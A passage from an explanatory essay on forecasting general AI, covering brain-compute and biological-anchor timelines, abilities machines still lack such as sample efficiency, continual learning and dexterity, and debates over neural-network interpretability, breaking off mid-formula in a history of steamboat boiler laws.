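Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may have had another 1.1 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence required seven hard steps, meaning extremely unlikely ones, only about 21% of the planets that succeeded would have done so as early as Earth. If it required a hundred, only about three in ten billion would have. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the same model implies that at most one of them came in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The timing is also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, because it should then have appeared much earlier.

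This only partly defends the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't seriously weaken it, but they also say that getting from "evolution could do it" to "engineers can do it soon" requires independent grounds for confidence in engineers. Rerunning evolution on a computer would avoid that assumption, but they estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. Shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of $10^{5}$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$, and they found no good way to tell which.

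### Engines and bird muscle

Brains might still help to forecast general AI if flight arrived when machines matched birds on some measure. Kokotajlo guessed that the important measure was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who predicts a working flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle on this ratio. A sceptic in the dialogue replies that nobody even knows how birds soar or steer.

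Kokotajlo first looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then plotted the ratios of other engines by date. They rose over time, and powered flight came at about the time they reached the level of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

The data are rough. His assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, many of the steam-engine points use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the bird line comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that better figures would change the picture much. But it is also unclear why bird muscle should be the threshold for an aeroplane. In level flight, an aircraft of weight $W$ moving at speed $V$ needs a useful power of

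$$P=\frac{W\,V}{L/D}$$

where $L/D$ is its lift divided by its drag. Doubling $L/D$ halves the power it needs, so the better wings that the Wrights found in their tunnel could make up for a weaker engine. A strong engine was not enough either, as Langley's failure shows. So engines probably did determine roughly when flight became possible, but the close match with birds may be partly luck.

Fusion shows why this sort of milestone can mislead. Experimental reactors got hotter than the Sun's core decades ago, but they also had to hold the hot gas together for long enough, and there is still no fusion power station. Someone in 1950 who thought temperature was the important variable could have predicted one soon after reactors passed that temperature. People who choose the variable after the fact, as with flight, can always find one that fits. Kokotajlo made his guess before he saw the data,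 but he himself calls the result weak evidence, and it is only one case.

### Brain-lifetime compute

The equivalent quantity for AI is usually computing power. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second would more likely than not be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He considers $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible and sees less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed.

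Carlsmith's preferred method counts signals. According to his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and an average nerve cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals across synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal's effect, which leads to the range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He also scaled up from the retina, whose function is easier to study. Moravec's old estimate for the retina leads to $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the whole brain, while recent neural networks that imitate retinal cells suggest $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the networks may use far more operations than the task requires.

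He compares his task to counting the bricks in the only bridge anyone has built. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but far fewer might do, and having enough bricks doesn't mean knowing how to build one. His figure also covers only running a working system, and training one takes much more.

To turn it into a yardstick for training, we can multiply it by the length of a human life so far. A billion seconds is about 32 years. (Stopping at age 18 would cut the result by a bit less than half, which hardly matters when the estimate is this rough.) The central estimate of brain-lifetime compute is then

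$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

OpenAI used about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the figure for GPT-4 at about $2\times10^{25}$. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the figure for xAI's Grok 4 at about $5\times10^{26}$. This table divides each model's training compute by the brain-lifetime figure.

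| Brain, FLOP per second | Brain-lifetime compute | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 10 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 0.1 | 20 | 500 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 0.001 | 0.2 | 5 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

On the central estimate, developers passed the milestone between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. At the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, they had passed it by GPT-3, and at the high end they passed it between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Only the last row, which he thinks unlikely, puts the milestone well beyond these models.

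Whether the optimist's forecast has come true depends on the definition of general AI. If GPT-4 counted, the forecast was about as accurate as the one for flight. If general AI means a system that outperforms a leading professional in every desk job, the "few years" it was supposed to take after the milestone have passed or nearly passed.

### Counting connections instead

Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure the milestone, but his version required a network to be as big as a brain and trained for as long as a lifetime. Measuring by size gives a quite different date. In 2021 he put the largest networks at one-thousandth the size of the brain. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about one six-hundredth of the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses. Some openly published models of 2025 had about $10^{12}$ weights, or one-hundredth of that number of synapses.

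The leading companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, so any trend is a guess. An increase from 175 billion weights to $10^{12}$ in five years is a little under sixfold. At that rate, models would reach $10^{14}$ weights in about 2038 and $10^{15}$, the upper estimate for synapses, in about 2045. It also isn't clear that one weight should count as one synapse.

The dates differ because developers use their computing differently from brains. A standard approximation for the training compute of a language model is

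$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use and $D$ the number of word fragments in the training text. With $10^{14}$ weights, a budget of $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough for only about 1.7 billion fragments. Developers get better results from the same budget with a much smaller network and far more text. A person has an enormous network and comparatively little experience, so today's models passed the brain in total computing while staying well behind it in size. If size is what allows people to learn from so little, then total compute is the wrong yardstick, and sample efficiency is one of the missing abilities that might matter.

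### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential brain-based forecast tried to deal with this uncertainty by using several yardsticks at once. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated it in 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were very much in flux. She forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so her target isn't quite the same as general AI.

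Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Ajeya Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept. The computation that "trained" the brain should be enough to train a machine, but there is no single obvious way to count it, so she used six hypotheses. One counts what a brain computes while a person grows up. Another counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first nerve cells evolved, for which her report has a median of about $10^{41}$ FLOP, though a later retrospective gives $10^{45}$. Others estimate the computation needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain, which depends on how long its tasks are, because a system gets feedback on a year-long project far less often than on a sentence.

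She weighted these hypotheses and estimated when someone could afford the required compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called the whole approach a trick that never works. The essay, a series of imagined conversations, opens with Moravec, who projected in a 1988 book that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that if you don't know how intelligence works, an estimate of what the brain does tells you very little about what a very different machine would need. He also expected AI earlier than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would look for new methods that made her calculation irrelevant.

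### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026, a median forecast in the 2050s looked too late to many people who follow AI closely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mainly blames the estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, which has nothing to do with the brain.

Cotra admitted she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the picture-recognition network of 2012, had halved every 16 months or so. She thought progress on transformative AI would be slower, and her figure came to about 30% a year. Later estimates put it at about 200% a year for leading models. Combined with smaller errors, such as ignoring that companies would train their models for longer, this meant that she and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected "effective compute" to grow 3.6-fold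 a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. (Effective compute is the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.)

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait is

$$\text{years}=\frac{\log(\text{compute needed}/\text{compute now})}{\log g}.$$

Astral Codex Ten describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, closing it would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's actual model was more complicated and gave later dates. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

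The brain estimate has little effect on the forecast while growth is this fast. By the same formula, an estimate that is too low by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would move it by 17 years. So the forecast depends much more on whether companies can keep expanding and improving their training than on anything neuroscientists might discover about synapses.

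Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks this partly vindicates Cotra, because progress has been smooth and measurable, as she assumed, and removing her strangest yardsticks hardly changes the answer. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, sides with Yudkowsky. It argues that rough estimates are fine when each step is off by a factor of about two, since five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five, but not when one of the steps has no connection to reality. Its example is the evolution yardstick, more than 90% of which comes from nematode worms. It compares Alexander's claim that the highest and lowest yardsticks cancel out to a politician using the same argument to defend an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and a visit by generous aliens.

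The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Since about 2024, models have got better results by working through a problem at length before answering. Alexander considers this a minor change on the scale of Cotra's model, but according to the reply, it explains a large part of the recent speed-up. Longer reasoning doesn't remove the need for computing, though, because it uses more every time someone runs the model.

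The reply seems right that the yardsticks were never good evidence of what general AI requires. And although correcting the inputs in 2025 gives a date of 2030, that doesn't make the 2020 forecast a success. Still, Cotra's framework let people find out which input was wrong and by how much, whereas Yudkowsky offered few numbers that anyone could check.

### Forecasts in 2026

Astral Codex Ten reports that the dates people discussed for general AI in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median is later, at 2050, while OpenAI's president thinks general AI has already arrived. Much of this spread comes from different definitions of general AI, so the dates can't simply be averaged.

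Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do, which gives them more direct evidence than the brain does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. Using the trend in these estimates to forecast general AI still requires a guess about how long a task such a system must manage. Alexander cites a guess that AI systems could seriously speed up their own development once they can manage tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander doubts that the figure needs to be as long as a year, since people can split most projects into shorter tasks.

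## Which abilities of brains do machines still lack, and do they matter?

People learn from far less data than machines do, keep learning all their lives, run on very little power and are skilled with their hands. The lack of any of these abilities could delay general AI, but only if general AI needs that ability and engineers can't soon supply it or work around its absence.

### Learning from little data

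Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Children hear a few million words a year, and up to about 100 million by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

This comparison leaves out everything children see. LeCun estimates that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and that the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second:

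$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

A young child takes in about as much data through vision as there is in the text used to train the largest language models. LeCun concludes that text can't supply the knowledge of the world that children get by seeing. But blind children also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words to learn.

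Companies have also had little reason to train models on less text. In the BabyLM contest, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. The 2023 winners scored higher on the contest's own language tests than models trained on trillions of words, though the winners went over the same text many times. Nobody has trained a model with a 13-year-old's general abilities on so little text.

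A model that has already had its enormous training can sometimes learn a new task very quickly. The games of ARC-AGI-3 measure this by counting actions, and at the test's launch the score for each level was

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, not 10%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved between requests, used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

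That baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. Astra therefore learns these games faster than a typical person, but not necessarily faster than a good player. At the launch, The Decoder described a harder baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on or how Astra would do.

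General AI probably doesn't need to learn from scratch with as little data as a child does, because a company can pay for the long training once and then copy the result. But it does need to learn quickly where little data exists, such as in a new science or a firm with unusual customers. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging evidence that long training can provide this ability, at least in small games with fixed rules.

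### Learning after training

Continual learning means improving with experience without losing existing knowledge and skills. The brain does this by changing its connections throughout life. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and simply training it further on new material can damage its old skills. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, lists the lack of open-ended learning among the main weaknesses of language models.

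Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread widely through the brain and let it adapt to a new situation within seconds or minutes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes a theoretical proposal by Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University to give artificial networks similar signals so that they could learn continually.

Developers work around the problem by letting the model keep text to consult later. Many commercial models can take in about a million word fragments at once, or some 750,000 words. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years would hear 750,000 in about five weeks. When a job involves more text than the model can take in, the software has to summarise or discard some of it.

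How the software does this can matter more than how long the model thinks. In the official ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was discarded after every action, and it scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it reached 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI's title, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), claims only a tripling, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score without them.

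People could object that the credit belongs to the extra software. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but not software written for the test. This distinction is reasonable because, with software handwritten for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, work across all the games.

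Notes still don't amount to years of experience in a job. An accountant who has spent ten years with a client knows many things that nobody has written down, and no one has yet shown that notes can replace that knowledge. Developers can also retrain a model every few months on what its earlier version did. That might be enough for general AI, and it would have one advantage over human learning, since every copy of the model would learn from the same experience.

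### Energy

A data centre that draws 500 megawatts uses as much power as 25 million brains at 20 watts each, though it may be serving millions of people. It is fairer to compare the energy used for a single task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 43 seconds. Many people would take longer than that to write the answer. But Google's figure leaves out training, and hard problems that need long reasoning use much more energy.

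The brain appears to need far less energy for training than machines do. It uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours over 32 years, while one published estimate for training GPT-3 in 2020 is 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times as much. Leo Kozachkov, a researcher at IBM, told Quanta Magazine that scientists disagree about how to make this comparison, because the brain's training might also include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

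The chips themselves may not be far behind the brain in energy efficiency. On Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain gets $5\times10^{13}$ operations from each joule of energy. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, gets about $1.4\times10^{12}$ at its theoretical peak, so the brain is about 35 times as efficient. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, $10^{13}$ operations a second, the chip would be more efficient.

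Energy is a cost, not an ability, so it matters mainly if it makes general AI too expensive. For work that costs \$50 an hour, the Forecasting Research Institute's fivefold limit is \$250 an hour. At \$0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for 1,250 kilowatts of continuous power, enough for 62,500 brains. The same sum also has to cover chips, buildings and developers, but electricity alone is unlikely to rule out general AI.

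The total price can still be too high. Astra's 99.9% run cost \$18,817. The test set contains at most 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games, because the other 25 are public demonstrations, so the run cost at least \$171 a game. ARC Prize paid people about \$12.78 for each game they attempted, plus \$5 for each one they finished. Astra was at least nine times as expensive as a person, which is over the Institute's limit. This may soon change. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November model beat Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

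### Skilled action in the physical world

Skilled action means moving a body to change the world reliably, even when objects slip, bend or turn up in the wrong place. A person can usually load a washing machine in an unfamiliar house on the first try, using hands that each have about 17,000 touch receptors.

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote code to move the robot while separate software kept it balanced. They practiced each of ten tasks five times and could save instructions for themselves, then attempted the tasks in rooms with a different layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, a score that includes partial credit, and fully succeeded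 in 61 of its 100 attempts.

All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They struggled mostly with grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

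Some of this weakness comes from the controls rather than the model. The robotics group Robocurve asked GPT-6 or a later Astra model to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then made a simple change, letting the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, though a person can do the job in seconds.

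Robots trained for one job do much better. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, or about one mistake in every 25 parts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the usual training method, described in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way using only cameras, although the tester who set those tasks had thought the robots would need to sense force.

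If general AI means mental work, it doesn't need hands, since it could design an experiment and ask a technician to carry it out.

### Long jobs at a computer

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that machines can get far without these abilities. OpenAI says Astra has reached the ceiling of the FrontierMath Tier 4 test. But each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile question. OpenAI also paid for the test's development and has had access to many of its problems.

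The 108 office tasks in OSWorld 2.0 include submitting an expenses claim and filling in a student visa form, and Epoch AI says that a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each. A program checks an average of 27 points in each task. The partial score is the share of those points that a model gets right, while full completion means getting all of them right in the same task. Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI test results, lists these scores among others:

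| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with changes to tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped to create the test | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% |

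The exact ranking is unreliable because the tests were run by different groups in different ways. But the gap between the two columns appears in every complete row, and it matters because an expenses claim with one wrong number may be useless. Models tend to fail badly at some tasks and finish others perfectly. If Opus 5 had an independent 68.3% chance of earning each of 27 points, it would complete a whole task about once in 30,000 attempts, but it actually does so nearly a third of the time.

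Newer models have the same difficulty with reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, the model would get each one right about 91% of the time, and an employer would want to know which answers were wrong.

Oddly, the same systems that can do research mathematics struggle with forms. One likely reason is that developers can reward millions of automatically checked mathematical answers, while an office job gives slower and vaguer feedback. If so, better practice environments may be enough to fix the problem. But the models may instead lack a general way to keep track of a changing situation, in which case more practice on forms won't help much with the next kind of job.

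### The case that something brain-like is missing

LeCun thinks language models lack a proper model of how the world changes when someone acts on it. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that predicts the important features of what will happen next, but not every detail, and uses those predictions to plan. It would also have a fixed, built-in source of discomfort and satisfaction, somewhat like an animal's drives. The robot results fit his view that skill with words doesn't bring physical skill. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit his view of language models less well, because Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behave and planned several moves ahead.

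Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, puts more weight on what the brain rewards. In 2016 he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain trains its areas on many different goals, which change as a child grows. A language model's basic training has only one goal, predicting the next word. Marblestone thinks much of the brain's evolution may have gone into these reward signals, which may explain how people learn so much from so little. For example, a simple inborn detector that makes a baby look at faces would give the rest of the brain plenty of useful material to learn from.

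He argued for more brain research of this kind in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *The Maintenance-Free Mind*, a hostile blog post written with the help of chatbots, complains that he could not name a finding that AI developers could use now. The complaint is reasonable about the timing, but it doesn't show that the reward signals are unimportant.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, divides the brain in a similar way. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he says more than 90% of the human brain's volume is a learning subsystem that starts with almost no useful knowledge. The rest is a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains inborn reflexes and supplies rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He expects language models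 to stop improving before they become powerful enough to be very dangerous, and thinks general AI will use something like the brain's learning method.

Byrnes's general argument is that some tasks have one best algorithm. Several people independently invented the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, and he would expect aliens to use it too. Perhaps the brain's method is similarly the best one for getting things done in the world. But the Fourier transform is an exactly defined calculation, and getting things done in the world may be more like flight, a looser goal that birds and aeroplanes reach in very different ways. Byrnes also has more specific reasons, which he keeps private because he fears they would help people build general AI sooner. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders can't judge them.

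In his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that understanding the brain well enough to copy its learning principles is far easier than understanding it fully. Engineers would need to know the rules by which the cortex learns, but not everything an adult's cortex has learned. He expects a machine built this way to be nearly as hard to interpret as a language model. People could see that it had rejected an idea, but would struggle to tell what the idea was. So even if Byrnes is right about what is missing, people would still be building general AI without a complete science of the brain.

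### The case against

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* predicts that AI will keep moving away from neuroscience. It cites transformers, which are surprisingly powerful even though they have no sense of time passing. There is also reason to doubt confident claims about what transformers will never do, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models are taking only months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

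Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that he is wary of comparing AI with animals, because evolution produced animals by a very different process. He called language models ghosts that imitate what people have written, and described their basic training as a crude substitute for evolution. The second comparison gives some reason to think training can supply what people get from their genes. But in the same interview he put general AI about a decade away, partly because models could not learn continually and were still poor at using computers.

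People often use Sutton's bitter lesson to defend scaling up language models, but in September 2025 he told Patel that these models are a dead end. He said they learn to imitate people, have no real goal of their own, and don't learn from what happens after they act. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Developers have since addressed part of his complaint by rewarding models for solving problems and completing tasks, but they mostly haven't addressed learning after release.

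### What would count against each side

Byrnes says he would be wrong about the limits of language models if one founded a company and built it into a billion-dollar business without people making the decisions. LeCun's view would be weakened if a system built mainly on a language model could work in unfamiliar kitchens after a few demonstrations. Marblestone's would be weakened if repeated, well-funded attempts to train networks with many brain-like rewards still needed as much data as before.

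The opposite case would look much weaker if developers spent ten times as much on training and practice environments and the share of tasks fully completed on new tests like OSWorld 2.0 hardly rose. It would be weaker still if a rival system using learning rules taken from the brain then passed those tests with a fraction of the data. A slow year for language models wouldn't be enough evidence, because a shortage of money or chips, or government limits, could also cause one.

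## Do AI developers understand the systems they build?

Developers know how they built a language model, but they can rarely explain why it gave one answer and not another, which is what someone relying on it would most like to know. Nobody can tell what a model is able to do just by inspecting its internals, which is partly why people can disagree for years about what language models lack.

### A short recipe and a long result

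Developers choose a network's design, goal and data, but training sets the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and even a printout of every calculation it makes on a picture doesn't reveal how it tells a cat from a dog.

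Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this gap may be permanent. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 reasonable possibilities each, there are $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games, and a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves about $10^{1599.7}$. A good Go network has to store many such rules in its weights. A system that can do most of what people do should be even harder to summarise, because so much of what people know can't be worked out from general principles, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. The only compact explanation of these networks may therefore be an explanation of how they learn.

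Lillicrap and Kording make a good argument that a complete description of a neural network has to be long, but an explanation of one answer can leave out most of the network. For example, explaining why a network labeled a picture a cat doesn't require describing how it recognizes balloons. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that someone may eventually find a compact description of the whole network.

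For very small networks, researchers already have. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tells of a researcher who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but it had suddenly begun to get new ones right. When this happens, the network usually becomes simpler inside. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues worked out what one such network was doing. It had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and it did so by turning them into angles and using a formula from school trigonometry:

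$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. But it had a single, exactly defined task, unlike a language model, which has a huge number of vague ones.

### A chip that engineers already understood

Interpretability researchers can measure and change every number in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such access helps in understanding a system. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they analysed the chip with methods neuroscientists use on brains.

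"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games when disabled. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game. In fact, each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation.

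They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to features of a picture. They found strong matches, but those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for tracing how parts of the chip influence each other correctly identified some connections but missed an obvious one.

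The chip is very different from a brain. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can give a neural network a task that simple. The study still gives good reason to distrust an interpretability method until someone has tried it on a system whose workings are known.

### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks without knowing why they worked.

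LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's complaint insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He compared the complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complex one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm by leading researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

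Whether some inventions on the list came before their theory depends on which theory one picks. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had made them, so radio came before its theory only if that theory is information theory. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. But LeCun is probably right that researchers who insisted on having a theory first would have missed the most successful method in AI.

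In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would teach newcomers what the best builders know by intuition. *Google AI Expert* reports that in 2018 he and his colleagues proposed, among other things, removing parts of a program one at a time to see whether it still works. Disabling parts explained little about the microprocessor, but it is a reasonable way to find out which of a program's tricks are unnecessary.

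Rahimi also worried that AI had become too important to society for alchemy, though he thought such methods were fine for a photo-sharing service. LeCun's list of inventions that worked before anyone could explain them doesn't address this worry. It shows that progress without theory is possible, but not that the people nearby were safe. Watt, for example, thought high-pressure steam was too dangerous and kept his steam engines close to atmospheric pressure, but later builders used higher pressures.

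### Steamboats and the boiler laws

By one count, exploding boilers on American steamboats, which used high-pressure engines, had killed more than two thousand people by 1838. Congress had discussed banning such engines from steamboats in 1824. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about boilers, and the resolution did not pass. The government later paid the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors, to find out why boilers burst. This was the first federally funded technical investigation.

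The Institute's members ran experiments on boilers and rejected a popular theory that water on hot iron turned into explosive hydrogen. They also found that the taps that crews used to check the water level gave false readings, and that a glass tube was more reliable.

Congress's first boiler law, passed in 1838, required inspections but gave inspectors no real standard to apply. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law. The new law required engineers to have licences and boats to carry a safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Once a year, inspectors filled each boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks instead of exploding.

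The law also limited the working pressure. The stress $\sigma$ in the wall of a round boiler is

$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t}$$

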